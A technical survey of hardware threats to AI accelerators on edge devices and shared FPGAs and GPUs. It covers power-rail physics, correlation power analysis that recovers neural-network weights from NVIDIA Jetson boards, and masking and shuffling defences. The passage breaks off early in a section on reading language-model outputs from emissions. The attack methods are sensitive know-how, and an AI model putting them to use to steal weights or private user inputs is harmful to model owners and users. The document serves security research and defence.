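# Threat models for AI accelerators on shared edge hardware: physical access, shared power rails and co-located tenants

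## Edge accelerators, shared power and the parts of a threat model

An AI accelerator is hardware built or configured to run neural networks faster, or with less energy, than a general-purpose processor can. Many accelerators are in guarded data centres. Others are in edge devices, such as cameras, drones, glucose sensors and electricity grid controllers, which run the model where the data are collected. This gives quicker answers, keeps private data off the network and lets the device keep working when its connection fails. It also makes the hardware easier for strangers to reach. Someone can take a drone and open it on a workbench, which is much harder to do with a server in a locked hall.

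Accelerators are exposed in another way when several users who do not trust one another, called tenants, share a chip or board at the same time. One tenant's program or circuit may have no data connection to another's, but both draw current from the same supply.

A threat model states what a system's designers want to protect, from whom, and what access, knowledge and resources that attacker has. Without one, a report that someone has stolen an AI model from a chip is hard to interpret. The thief may have had the chip on a bench for two weeks, with an identical board to practise on and knowledge of the model's layout, or may only have run a program on the same hardware.

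### GPUs, fixed chips and FPGAs

A graphics processing unit (GPU) has many small arithmetic units that apply the same instructions to large blocks of numbers. Anyone who shares it controls it by writing software. A fixed neural-network chip, of the kind found in plug-in USB accelerators, has arithmetic circuits that are fixed at manufacture, and users load a model and feed it data. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) leaves the factory as a grid of unconfigured logic blocks, memories and wires. A file called the bitstream configures these into a circuit the user has designed, and loading a new bitstream replaces that circuit.

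The design of a chip affects what leaks from it. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) surveys attacks through side channels, the unintended physical or timing signals that reveal what a device is computing. On GPUs, some attacks time the delays when the chip switches from one user's program to another's, and others pick up electromagnetic emissions. FPGAs and fixed chips show predictable patterns in their power use and emissions during heavy computation. One attack in the survey reconstructed a network's structure even though the memory was encrypted. It used the pattern of reads and writes, which reveals the structure because each layer writes its output to memory and the next layer reads it straight back as input.

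FPGA tenants can build their own circuits, while GPU tenants are limited to the instructions and sensors that the manufacturer provides. Zeitouni, Dessouky and Sadeghi (2020), in *On the Security Challenges and Risks of Multi-Tenant FPGAs in the Cloud*, explain that an operator can divide the chip into regions and load a new circuit into one while the rest keep running. The regions are logically isolated but share the supply voltage. A tenant who can load any circuit can therefore build one that senses the voltage or one that only wastes power. Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026), in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, note that commercial clouds such as Amazon's still give each FPGA to one customer at a time, so for now FPGAs with co-located tenants are found mostly in laboratories.

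GPU sharing is already a product feature at the edge. Jetson is NVIDIA's line of small GPU boards for robots, cameras and industrial machines. NVIDIA's *Deploy Agentic-Ready AI at the Edge with Memory Efficiency* describes how the GPU on the Jetson Thor board splits into two instances, with 12 and 8 multiprocessors. A robot can run motion control on one instance and a language model on the other, so that the language model does not delay the motors. NVIDIA's technical documentation, *Multi-Instance GPU (MIG)*, recommends the feature for "separate applications or tenants on a single Jetson device". Each instance has its own compute units, cache and memory bandwidth, but both use the same physical memory, according to *Jetson Thor MIG support*, a post on the company's developer forum. NVIDIA's list of dedicated resources does not include the power supply. This omission is not evidence of a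 leak, but it leaves open whether the instances are electrically isolated from each other.

### What an attacker may want

The obvious target is the model. Its architecture is the arrangement of its layers and the connections between them, and its weights are the numbers learned in training. Someone who has both can run a working copy without paying for the data or the computing used to train it. But stealing weights takes longer than stealing an encryption key. As Mohammadi and colleagues point out, a key is short and has a fixed length, whereas a network may have billions of parameters, and an error in an early layer distorts everything the later layers compute.

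Besides running a stolen model, an attacker can search it at leisure for inputs that make it fail, as Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Such inputs often work against other models trained for the same task. An attacker who captures one camera can therefore endanger every other camera of its type without touching them.

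Inputs and outputs are a separate asset because they usually belong to the user, not the company that made the model. Data may be encrypted in transit and in storage, but an ordinary accelerator computes on decrypted values, which a side channel can expose during the computation. Etim and colleagues give the example of a medical model that classifies scans as malignant or benign. Another tenant on the same chip who learned only the category of each scan would still have learned something very private.

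Some attackers target the correctness of results or the availability of the device rather than secrets. Fault injection disturbs hardware so that it computes or stores a wrong value. To attack availability, an attacker may crash the chip. *Neighbors From Hell* (Boutros, Hall and colleagues, 2020) also mentions an attack on battery-powered devices that feeds the model inputs crafted to use as much energy as possible. Defences can create further ways to attack availability. Many FPGAs can erase their keys when a sensor detects tampering, and Oesch and colleagues observe that anyone able to trigger this response deliberately could shut down a satellite or a heart monitor at a critical moment.

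Protecting one of these assets does little to protect the others. Keeping a network's weights secret does not prevent it from misclassifying a doctored image, and the weights may leak with every output even if the network always computes correctly.

### Reach, knowledge and budget

Security researchers usually begin with what the attacker can reach. Oesch and colleagues describe four profiles, ordered roughly by access:

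- **Query access.** The attacker chooses inputs, including what a sensor sees, and observes the outputs that the device exposes by design.
- **Software control.** The attacker controls an application, a driver or the operating system, outside whatever part of the device its designers trust.
- **Device capture.** The attacker holds the device and can read its storage, use its debug ports, measure its power or emissions and attempt limited fault injection.
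- **Laboratory access.** The attacker can also take the chip out of its package and place microscopic probes on it.

They add that these do not form a strict ranking. A person holding a device does not automatically control the software in its protected parts, and someone who controls software can sometimes cause faults that one would expect to require workbench equipment.

The most common protected part is a trusted execution environment, a processor region that other software, including the operating system, cannot read or change. Designers built it to resist attacks from software. Le Gonidec, Méndez Real and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Not Trust Power Management* that it typically offers no protection against someone with physical access. Encrypting an FPGA's bitstream is similarly limited because it hides the circuit but not the weights that the circuit loads separately from outside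 memory, which need their own protection.

A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Most work on stealing weights assumes an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. Many attacks also rely on profiling, which means training the attack on labelled recordings before using it on the victim. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021), a survey, describes a profiling stage in which the attacker has an exact copy of the system, knows fully how the network runs on it and has full control of its inputs. The attacker may know much less about the real victim and have much less control over it.

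A side-channel trace, which is a recording of a signal over time, is of little use until the attacker can tell which stretch of it belongs to which computation. Attackers therefore look for a trigger, a signal that marks when the relevant computation begins. Etim and colleagues assume that their attacker can find one, perhaps by watching for the burst of traffic when a new image arrives. They also assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture, and they say that the attack benefits from knowing how the victim has laid out the arithmetic in circuits. They give reasons for each assumption, such as the wide use of open-source designs, but an attack that needs all of them is open to considerably fewer people than everyone who shares the chip.

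A threat model also covers the attacker's resources. According to Oesch and colleagues, a meaningful security claim includes limits on the attacker's queries or traces, time, equipment and captured devices. Evaluation laboratories turn similar quantities into formal ratings. The number of captured devices matters because some defences give each device a slightly different model, and the benefit probably shrinks as the attacker captures more of them.

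*PermuteV* (Narkthong and Xu, 2025), which presents a processor design that resists electromagnetic eavesdropping, uses a typical threat model for small edge devices. The attacker has physical access, can choose inputs and see outputs, and has equipment for recording emissions. The paper excludes attacks by malicious software on the grounds that such devices run simple programs for a single tenant. That assumption seems right for a microcontroller in a light switch, but it would be a poor one for a Jetson Thor running two tenants' models side by side.

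### A neighbour who fits none of the profiles

An attacker who rents part of an FPGA is difficult to classify. They have their own circuit a few millimetres from the victim's, and can use it to measure and disturb the power supply. Oesch and colleagues list those powers under device capture, for someone holding the board. Query access does not describe this attacker, who may never send the victim an input and, in the scenario of Etim and colleagues, does not see the outputs, which return securely to their owner. Software control is closer, but the attacker need not control any of the victim's software, operating system or drivers.

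| Attacker | Holds the device | Can measure the supply | Can disturb the supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | No | No | No |
| Software control | No | On some chips, through built-in sensors | On some chips, through power management |
| Device capture | Yes | Yes, with instruments | Yes, within limits |
| Laboratory access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FPGA neighbour | No | Yes, with a circuit loaded onto the chip | Yes, with a circuit loaded onto the chip |

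*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) still states that attacks through power, emissions and hardware faults "require physical access". The 2021 survey of embedded networks had already separated the attacker's access from the physical property under attack, which seems the better approach. *NonSense* (2026), a study of sensors meant to detect tampering with FPGAs, first describes an intruder who alters the chip's voltage, clock or temperature by hand, then acknowledges that a cloud user might cause a similar glitch by uploading a malicious circuit.

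Ordinary processors have the same problem in a milder form. Modern chips adjust their own voltage and clock speed to save energy, and they let software read sensors and request changes. Le Gonidec and colleagues date the first side-channel attacks through these controls to 2015 and the first fault attacks to 2017. Two of the fault attacks, CLKSCREW and Plundervolt, used software to cause faults that broke the trusted execution environments of Arm and Intel processors. Attacks of this kind need no equipment, carry no risk of damaging the target and can spread to many machines at once. Le Gonidec and colleagues say designers were slow to anticipate them because hardware attacks had always required someone to be present, so many threat models left hardware attacks out.

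### From the regulator to the chip

The power delivery network is the set of regulators, capacitors and wiring that supplies a chip, and a power rail is one supply voltage within it. Boutros and colleagues trace the path for an FPGA. A regulator on the board converts the board's voltage to the lower one that the chip needs. Current then crosses the board, where capacitors hold a little charge ready for sudden demands, passes through the balls of solder under the chip's package, and spreads through a network of fine wires on the silicon. The path has resistance and inductance, so the voltage that arrives at the transistors is slightly lower than the voltage that left the regulator. In simplified form, the loss is

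V_drop = I·R + L·ΔI/Δt

where I is the current, R the resistance of the path, L its inductance, and ΔI/Δt the rate at which the current changes. The term I·R lasts as long as the current flows. The term L·ΔI/Δt appears only while the current is changing, and it grows with the abruptness of the change.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a circuit suddenly draws an extra 10 amperes through a path with a resistance of 1 milliohm. The resistance lowers the voltage by 10 millivolts (10 A × 0.001 Ω). If the current takes 10 nanoseconds to rise, it changes at a billion amperes per second, and an inductance of 10 picohenries lowers the voltage by another 10 millivolts during the rise. The combined 20-millivolt drop is 2.5% of a 0.8-volt rail. If the same current rises over a microsecond instead, the inductive drop is only 0.1 millivolts.

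The formula leaves out the capacitors, which supply some of the current in short bursts and so reduce the inductive part of the drop. Boutros and colleagues use a fuller version, V_drop(s) = I(s)·Z(s), in which the impedance Z combines resistance, inductance and capacitance at each frequency. The capacitors help less the farther they are from a circuit, so the same event can cause different drops at two places on one chip.

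An attack depends on the part of the power path that attacker and victim share. One tenant's current lowers the voltage for everyone fed through that part, but the voltage drop in wiring that serves only one tenant does not reach the others. Separate rails shorten the shared part but rarely remove it, since the rails on a board usually start from one input.

Lower voltage makes transistors switch more slowly, and digital circuits have deadlines. Between one tick of the clock and the next, a signal has to leave a storage element, pass through some logic and settle at the next storage element. Boutros and colleagues write the condition as

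t_clk ≥ t_c2q + t_comb + t_setup + t_skew

Here t_clk is the time between clock ticks, and t_comb is the time a signal takes to pass through the slowest stretch of logic. The other terms are the time to leave the storage element (t_c2q), the time to settle at the next one (t_setup) and the difference in when the clock arrives across the chip (t_skew). Suppose the clock ticks every 4 nanoseconds and the delays add up to 3.8. If a voltage drop stretches those delays by 6%, they total 4.03 nanoseconds, and the next storage element may record a wrong value.

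### How data get into the power supply

In the kind of circuit that nearly all digital chips use, switching accounts for most of the power that varies with the work. Whenever a bit changes from 0 to 1 or back, the circuit charges or discharges a tiny capacitance, and different numbers cause different amounts of switching. To predict the power that a value will use, attackers often take its Hamming weight, the number of ones in its binary form. For an 8-bit value v with bits v₀ to v₇,

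HW(v) = v₀ + v₁ + … + v₇

Pixels of brightness 127 and 128 look almost identical, but their binary values, 01111111 and 10000000, have Hamming weights of 7 and 1, so a multiplier may draw noticeably different currents for them. Etim and colleagues say the physics supports recovering Hamming weights, but they regard reading brightness directly from the signal as an optimistic assumption.

A related measure, the Hamming distance, counts the bits that change when one value replaces another. For example, going from 127 to 128 changes all eight bits of a byte. *Hot Pixels* (2023) reports that the power, clock frequency and temperature of GPUs depend on this distance, in the graphics unit built into Apple's M1 chip and in separate AMD and NVIDIA cards.

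The data a chip processes can greatly affect how much power it draws. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra and colleagues (2022) ran the same matrix multiplication, the basic operation of neural networks, on an NVIDIA A100 data-centre GPU with different input values. The GPU drew 67% more average power with random values than with fixed ones, according to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a paper on training language models. Bhalachandra and colleagues attribute the difference to flipping bits. The GPU has 3,456 units for this arithmetic, each with 192 input bits, so more than 660,000 input bits can flip from one clock cycle to the next. A 2024 study by Gregersen and colleagues, also described in *Supercharging Olmo-core*, found power changes approaching 40% on the same GPU model, while the running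 time for a given number format stayed the same to the microsecond. Making every computation take the same time therefore does not hide the data from someone measuring the power.

These experiments compare very different inputs and average over a whole chip. An attacker has to distinguish much more similar inputs through a noisy power supply while other circuits are running. The experiments do show that the dependence exists on commercial GPUs running ordinary arithmetic.

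On a shared power supply, a neighbour can infer information about a victim's data from the current the victim draws. When the victim's multiplier handles a value with many ones, it draws more current, which lowers the shared voltage and slightly slows the neighbour's own circuit. The neighbour can measure that slowing with a time-to-digital converter, an on-chip circuit that measures signal delay and so tracks supply voltage. The neighbour can also disturb the victim through the same wires. A large, abrupt current draw slows the victim's logic, which may then miss the clock tick and compute a wrong value. Eavesdropping works with a tiny voltage drop because the attacker can average many measurements, but causing a fault takes a drop large enough to use up the victim's whole timing margin. Running the victim's circuit at a slower clock therefore makes faults less likely but does not stop the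 leak.

The signal an attacker can sense through a shared power supply weakens with distance but does not necessarily disappear. Zeitouni and colleagues compare attacks that used this signal to recover an encryption key. The attacker needed about 5,000 encrypted messages when it shared an FPGA with the victim, and 2.5 million when the two were on separate chips on the same board. Researchers also sent about six bits per second between FPGAs on separate boards that shared only an external power supply unit, though the sender was cooperating.

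## Recovering model weights from NVIDIA Jetson boards by electromagnetic measurement

A changing current produces a changing magnetic field, so a small probe held close to a chip can pick up much of the information in its power supply without the attacker cutting into the board's wiring. Researchers have used this signal since 2019 to recover weights from microcontrollers, which carry out one multiplication at a time, and later from FPGAs. On GPUs, they had recovered only model architectures until *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023; presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025) extracted individual weights from two of NVIDIA's Jetson boards. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) then attacked the matrix-multiplication units of the newer board. In both attacks on Jetson boards, the attacker has the board on a bench.

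### Guessing a weight and checking the guess

Both attacks use correlation power analysis, a method that cryptographers developed to recover encryption keys. It works the same way on electromagnetic traces as on power traces:

1. The attacker runs the device on many different inputs that they know, and records a trace for each.
2. They choose one multiplication and list every value that its secret weight could have.
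3. For each candidate, they calculate the result that the chip would have produced from each input. They then predict the size of the signal, usually from the result's Hamming weight or its Hamming distance from the previous value.
4. They measure how closely each candidate's predictions rise and fall with the recorded signal, and keep the candidate that matches best.

The measure in the last step is Pearson's correlation coefficient,

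ρ = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √( Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² )

where hᵢ is the predicted signal for input i, tᵢ is the recorded one, and h̄ and t̄ are their averages. It is near 1 or −1 when the two move together and near 0 when they are unrelated.

In a made-up example, a chip multiplies each input by a secret weight of 3, 5 or 7. If the input is 5, a weight of 3 would give 15, which is 1111 in binary, so the predicted Hamming weight is 4.

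| Input | Recorded signal | Prediction for weight 3 | Prediction for weight 5 | Prediction for weight 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 39 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 42 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.99** | **0.26** | **0.65** |

The weight is 3. The signal's units do not matter, because correlation ignores scale. With only four traces, a little more noise could easily give a wrong candidate the highest correlation, which is why real attacks need thousands or millions of traces. Some candidates would also tie. For example, a weight of 6 gives the same predictions as 3, because doubling a binary number only shifts its digits.

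A real network adds each product to a running total, which Horvath and colleagues call a partial sum:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼ·xⱼ

An attacker who already knows the earlier weights knows sⱼ₋₁, so the only unknown in sⱼ is the next weight. This makes the attack feasible, because a filter of nine 8-bit weights has 2⁷² possible settings, but recovering the weights one at a time means testing at most 9 × 256 = 2,304 candidates. Once the attacker has a whole layer, they can calculate its outputs, which are the known inputs for attacking the next layer. Any mistake carries over to the weights that follow.

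### What BarraCUDA recovered

Horvath and colleagues targeted EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network with about 5.3 million parameters, running on NVIDIA's TensorRT software. TensorRT's code is not public, and the order in which it adds up the products determines the partial sums, so they reverse-engineered the compiled program to find that order. They then found when each weight affects the signal by running statistical leakage tests on a profiling board, identical to the victim's, on which they could set the weights.

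The researchers removed the heatsinks, cooled the chips with a fan, and measured emissions with a near-field probe and an oscilloscope taking 10 billion samples a second. On both boards, they found usable signals over the chip and beside capacitors in the power supply.

The older board, the Jetson Nano, ran the network with 16-bit floating-point weights at 920 MHz. There were about 35,000 candidate values for each weight, assuming it lay between −5 and 5. The attack extracted 9,564 parameters from the first two layers, and no parameter needed more than 20 million traces. Collecting the traces took ten days, and aligning them took one or two more. The analysis took about six minutes per weight, or 40 days for all of them on one machine, but it can be split across many machines.

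The attack recovered 316 first-layer weights from a Jetson Orin Nano running the network with 8-bit integer weights at 625 MHz. It used 300,000 traces on average and 3 million at most. Collection and alignment took a day each. When the board processed 16 images at once, 500,000 traces were enough.

The attack on the Orin Nano stopped at the first layer because of how the GPU handles 8-bit numbers. One instruction multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds all four products to the total. In the first layer of this test, three of the four products added nothing, but in later layers the attacker has to guess four weights together, which gives 2³², or 4.3 billion, candidates. Horvath and colleagues suggest choosing input images so that three of the four values reaching a deeper layer are zero, but they leave open whether this works in practice.

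They also filled the network with random weights instead of trained ones.

### Why parallel work adds noise, and how Kraken reduces it

A GPU performs many multiplications at once, and the probe picks up the sum of their signals. If the attacker models only one multiplication, the others act as noise. In an ideal case with N independent signals of equal strength, the correlation ρ for the correct weight falls from 1 to 1/√N. The number of traces needed grows roughly as 1/ρ², so 16 parallel multiplications cut the correlation to 0.25 and require about 16 times as many traces.

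Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, simulated this effect and found that the signal-to-noise ratio approaches zero beyond 16 parallel units. In their circuit, every unit receives the same input but has its own secret weight. To predict the neighbouring units' signals, an attacker must guess their weights too, and the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test.

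GPU threads, however, often share a weight. NVIDIA's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps. In the matrix instruction that Kraken targets, a warp multiplies the same weights by 16 different rows of inputs, all of which the attacker knows. For each candidate weight, the attacker can therefore predict all 16 results and add up their signals:

P = HD(s₁, s₁′) + HD(s₂, s₂′) + … + HD(s₁₆, s₁₆′)

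Here HD is the Hamming distance, sᵢ is the running total for input row i before the instruction, and sᵢ′ is the total after it. The prediction includes fifteen signals that would be noise in a model of a single thread. The instruction also handles weights from other filters, which remain noise.

Horvath and colleagues reduce the number of measurements they need by combining several moments from each trace. A convolutional filter slides across the image, so the same weight is repeatedly applied to new inputs. They add the predicted signals for two or three of these moments and correlate the total with the square of the summed recordings. Cryptographers use similar combinations to defeat masking, a defence described below.

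They tested both ideas on an Orin Nano running a two-layer network with 32 filters in each layer. The attack recovered all 288 weights of the first layer. The paper gives two different averages for the warp model, 300,000 and 100,000 traces. In one example that combined three moments, the correct value of a weight ranked first after about 10,000 traces.

| | BarraCUDA, Jetson Nano | BarraCUDA, Orin Nano | Kraken, Orin Nano |
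|---|---|---|---|
| GPU clock | 920 MHz | 625 MHz | 920 MHz |
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer | 8-bit integer |
| Network | EfficientNet-B0, random weights | EfficientNet-B0, random weights | Two-layer test network |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer | 288, from one layer |
| Traces per weight | Up to 20 million | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million | 100,000 or 300,000 on average; about 10,000 in the best example |
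| Inputs | Known | Known, and chosen where four weights share a sum | Chosen, with three in four set to zero |

The Kraken paper compares its results with the "millions of traces" that BarraCUDA needed. That figure fits the older board and the worst cases on the newer Orin Nano, but BarraCUDA's average for 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano was already 300,000 traces. The warp model improves on that average by a factor of three at most, although Kraken's target was harder, with a clock almost 50% faster and matrix units that do more in parallel. The larger reduction seems to come from combining several moments, but the paper gives no average for that method.

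### A separate test through glass

*Kraken* also describes an exploratory experiment on an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, running the language model Llama 3.2 1B. Horvath and colleagues left the card unmodified and placed an antenna 100 cm from the chip, with a sheet of glass in between. They assumed the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights behind each result, which left 5,106 candidates for the eighth.

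They tried this for one weight in each of three matrices, recording 2 million traces (500 repetitions of 4,000 inputs). The correct values ranked first, fifth and twelfth. Blind guessing would rank them around 2,500th on average, so some information about the weights can be recovered from a metre away through glass. But the test identified only one weight outright, and only with seven others already known. They describe exploiting the signal at this distance as "not yet practical".

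### How much the attacker needs

Correlation analysis requires the exact numbers that enter the layer, so being able to point a smart camera at a chosen scene is not enough. Kraken's attack also requires three of every four inputs to be zero. The researchers could easily supply such inputs because they ran their own software on the boards. On a locked product, an attacker might have to replace the image sensor with a device that supplies chosen pixels, or first find a software flaw. Without chosen inputs, the attacker would have to recover four unknown weights at a time, which the researchers expect to require more traces.

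BarraCUDA's attacker must know the network's layers before starting. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, showed that a Jetson Nano's emissions can reveal them. Their classifier told 15 well-known networks apart with 99% accuracy, using only one trace from the victim. The test conditions were favourable, because the researchers slowed the GPU to 76 MHz, used a pin on the board as the trigger, and profiled and attacked the same device. The classifier also cannot recognise a network outside its 15 without further profiling. BarraCUDA's assumption that the attacker knows the layers is therefore reasonable for the many products that use standard architectures, but weaker for custom designs.

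In the BarraCUDA attack, the oscilloscope started recording when it detected the first layer's emissions, so no cooperating device had to send a trigger signal. Other programs running on the GPU could make this harder by adding noise, but Horvath and colleagues think the effect is limited on small boards, where one network often occupies the whole GPU.

The attacker needs the board for days, with its case open and its heatsink off, so the attack suits someone who has bought or stolen the product better than someone who has only a few minutes alone with it. The Orin Nano's chip has no metal lid, so removing the heatsink exposes the silicon. On a large graphics card, removing the heatsink risks overheating or damaging the chip.

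NVIDIA acknowledged the leak when the BarraCUDA team reported it, and advised users to prevent physical access. A factory can do this, but a company has no way to do it for cameras it sells to the public.

### From hundreds of weights to billions

BarraCUDA takes about five minutes to recover each 8-bit weight, so a billion weights would take 9,500 years on one machine, or about a year on 10,000 machines. Horvath and colleagues say they lacked the computing resources to extract a full model, but that a well-funded company or state could do it. They also expect attacking more layers to require no additional traces, because the method assumes nothing about a layer's inputs.

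Three of them co-wrote a later paper, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), that casts doubt on that expectation. It reports simulated attacks on complete, trained networks in which the attacker had the unrealistic advantage of reading the Hamming weight or Hamming distance without noise. Under these conditions, an attack on the AES cipher needs fewer than ten traces. Copying a network closely enough to match its accuracy took 5,000 traces for eight layers and 20,000 for eleven. For ResNet-18, counted there as 21 layers, 200,000 were not enough. The number of traces needed grew exponentially with depth and depended little on the total number of weights.

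They identify two main causes. A classifier discards information, so the values in its deeper layers vary less from one image to the next, and correlation analysis needs that variation to tell candidate weights apart. Realistic images help because they keep the deeper layers more active than the random inputs used in most earlier studies do.

Rounding is the other cause, because it hides small weights when the running total is large. A 16-bit floating-point number between 8 and 16 can change only in steps of about 0.0078. If the running total is 8 and the next product is 0.001 or 0.003, the chip stores 8 in both cases, so measuring the stored value cannot show which product was added.

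Adding a little noise to the simulation raised the number of traces needed a hundredfold. At a realistic noise level, the first layer alone took more than 10 million traces, the same order of magnitude as in BarraCUDA's measurements of 16-bit weights. The 8-bit results are less affected because integer sums have no rounding error, but an attacker would still face less variation in the deeper layers.

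Qaiss and colleagues add that a thief rarely needs an exact copy. A model with similar accuracy is often good enough and takes far fewer traces to recover. The figures of 5,000 and 20,000 above are already for this easier goal. Most language models with billions of parameters have more layers than ResNet-18, so recovering a whole one from its emissions looks infeasible with the published methods.

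### The fine-tuned adapter as a smaller target

The Kraken authors reply that the attacker may not need the whole model. Many companies start from a public model and adapt it with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the correction:

W′ = W + B·A

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the correction has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. Anyone can download W, so only the correction is secret.

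This is a good argument about the number of weights, but other difficulties remain. Developers usually add adapters throughout a model. To attack one in a deep layer, the thief must know that layer's inputs, which depend on every adapter before it, so errors still accumulate. Some developers also merge B·A into W before deployment. The chip then never processes the small matrices separately, and the thief would have to measure W′ precisely enough to detect a small change from W.

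An attacker also cannot easily set a language model's inputs to zero, because the model converts each word fragment into a fixed list of numbers. Horvath and colleagues estimate that an attacker who can hold the other inputs constant would have to test up to 2⁴⁴ combinations per weight, which they consider feasible with enough computing power. BarraCUDA's software tested about 35,000 candidates in six minutes. At that speed, testing 2⁴⁴ combinations would take more than 5,000 years per weight. Using fewer traces would shorten this considerably, but even a small adapter has tens of thousands of weights.

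Nobody has tested the argument on an adapter, since the RTX 4090 experiment measured ordinary first-layer weights. The argument is more convincing for a small image network whose developer retrained only the first layer or two, because BarraCUDA reached those layers.

### Masking and its cost

Masking splits each sensitive value into random parts, called shares, and computes on them separately. A chip might represent 13 as 200 and 69, which add up to 13 when the sum wraps around at 256. On the next run it might use 31 and 238. Each share is random on its own, so its signal is not correlated with 13.

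Masking slows inference and enlarges the chip. In the first masked neural-network accelerator, *MaskedNet* (2019), one inference took 7,248 clock cycles, compared with 3,192 without masking. The design masked most of the computation but protected the sign of each number with less overhead, by making its power use less distinctive. That protection began to leak after about 40,000 traces. *BoMaNet* (2020) fixed this weakness by masking the entire network. Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025) report in *Make Shuffling Great Again* that full masking multiplies latency by 3.5 and chip area by 5.9.

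A later design, ModuloNET, changed the network's arithmetic to suit masking. According to *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024), this cut the use of two of the main circuit resources by 34% and 43% compared with earlier masked designs, and the circuit passed leakage tests with up to a million traces. Puškáč and colleagues report that a later attack broke it using changes in power consumption caused by heat.

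Two shares protect against an attacker who examines one moment at a time. An attacker who combines the signals from both shares can still recover the secret, much as Kraken combines several moments. Adding shares makes this harder, but the overhead grows quadratically (*Double Strike*, 2026). The same paper breaks a lower-overhead defence that leaves out some of the network's multiplications. These masked accelerators run networks with one-bit weights on FPGAs. Both Jetson papers recommend masking but do not measure its overhead on a GPU.

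### Shuffling and the attack on the shuffle

Shuffling changes the order of the multiplications on every run without changing the network's output, so the attacker no longer knows which weight caused which part of the trace.

In *BlackJack*, Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues (2023) recovered all the weights of a small network on a microcontroller from 100 traces. When they shuffled the order of operations, the same kind of attack on another network produced a copy that was 11.7% accurate, compared with 92.9% for the original. They argue that an attacker has to account for every possible order, so stealing a single neuron with 64 weights would take about 10⁷⁸ years.

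That estimate is almost certainly far too high, because an attacker need not try every order. Each weight still appears at any given position about once in 64 runs, so its correlation there weakens but does not vanish. By the 1/ρ² rule, a correlation 64 times smaller requires roughly 4,000 times as many traces, or about 400,000 in this case. Ganesan and colleagues tested the defence with at most 1,000. Brosch and colleagues, cited by Puškáč and colleagues, had earlier estimated that a shuffled network with layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons would require 47 million measurements. Collecting that many would be a serious obstacle, although BarraCUDA collected 20 million in ten days.

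Shuffling can also fail completely if the shuffle leaks the order it produces. Software usually picks the order with the Fisher-Yates algorithm, which goes through a list and swaps each item with a randomly chosen one. To fit the random number to the right range, the processor takes the remainder of a division. On simple processors, the duration and power use of that division depend on the numbers involved. Ganesan and colleagues trained classifiers that read these numbers from a single trace with 100% accuracy. An attacker can then put the pieces of each trace back in order and proceed as if there were no shuffling.

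There are two published repairs. BlackJack generates the order in a small circuit inside the processor, without division. It adds 0.56% to the running time and 2.46% to the chip area, whereas software shuffling slowed the same networks by 101% on average and by 271% in the worst case. Puškáč and colleagues keep the shuffling in software, but mask the random number and replace the division with additions and subtractions. Their version takes 4% to 10% longer than an unprotected network. It probably adds so much less time than the software Ganesan and colleagues measured because it draws one order per layer instead of a new one for every neuron.

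In the test, the attacker recovered the unprotected network's weights after a few hundred traces, while the repaired shuffle prevented recovery over 50,000 traces. The attacker could still read the sign of the weight and count the neurons in each layer. The tested neuron had only seven multiplications to shuffle, which is a hard case for the defence.

Oesch and colleagues argue that researchers should test such defences against an attacker who knows about them and adapts, since the failure of a naive attack proves little. No such test exists yet for Jetson boards. A circuit like BlackJack's cannot be added to boards already in use. Software could change the order in which the GPU processes filters or parts of an image, but it cannot reorder the block of multiplications within each matrix instruction, because the hardware determines that order.

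## Recovering prompts and user inputs from nearby edge devices

Someone stealing model weights can repeat a measurement millions of times because the weights don't change between runs. A user's prompt passes through the device once, so an eavesdropper may have to recover it from a single trace. Attackers who target prompts therefore make their repeated measurements in advance, by profiling a similar device.

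Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, used profiling to identify words that a language model generated on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. The model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, ran on the board's CPU rather than on an accelerator, so the results apply most directly to small devices that run language models without one. A GPU does the same calculations at a higher clock speed and runs more of them in parallel. Alhalawani and colleagues expect this to make the attack harder but did not test it.

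### Why the last step reveals the word

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, it passes the text so far through all its layers and ends with a list of numbers called the hidden state. Llama 3.2 1B's hidden state has 2,048 numbers. The last step, the vocabulary projection, turns it into a score for each of the 128,256 tokens that the model could write next:

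z = W·h

Here h is the hidden state, W is a matrix with one row for each token, and z is the list of scores. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, and h is (2, 1). If the row for "cancer" is (3, 1), its score is 3×2 + 1×1 = 7. If the row for "holiday" is (1, 2), its score is 1×2 + 2×1 = 4, so the model is more likely to write "cancer" than "holiday".

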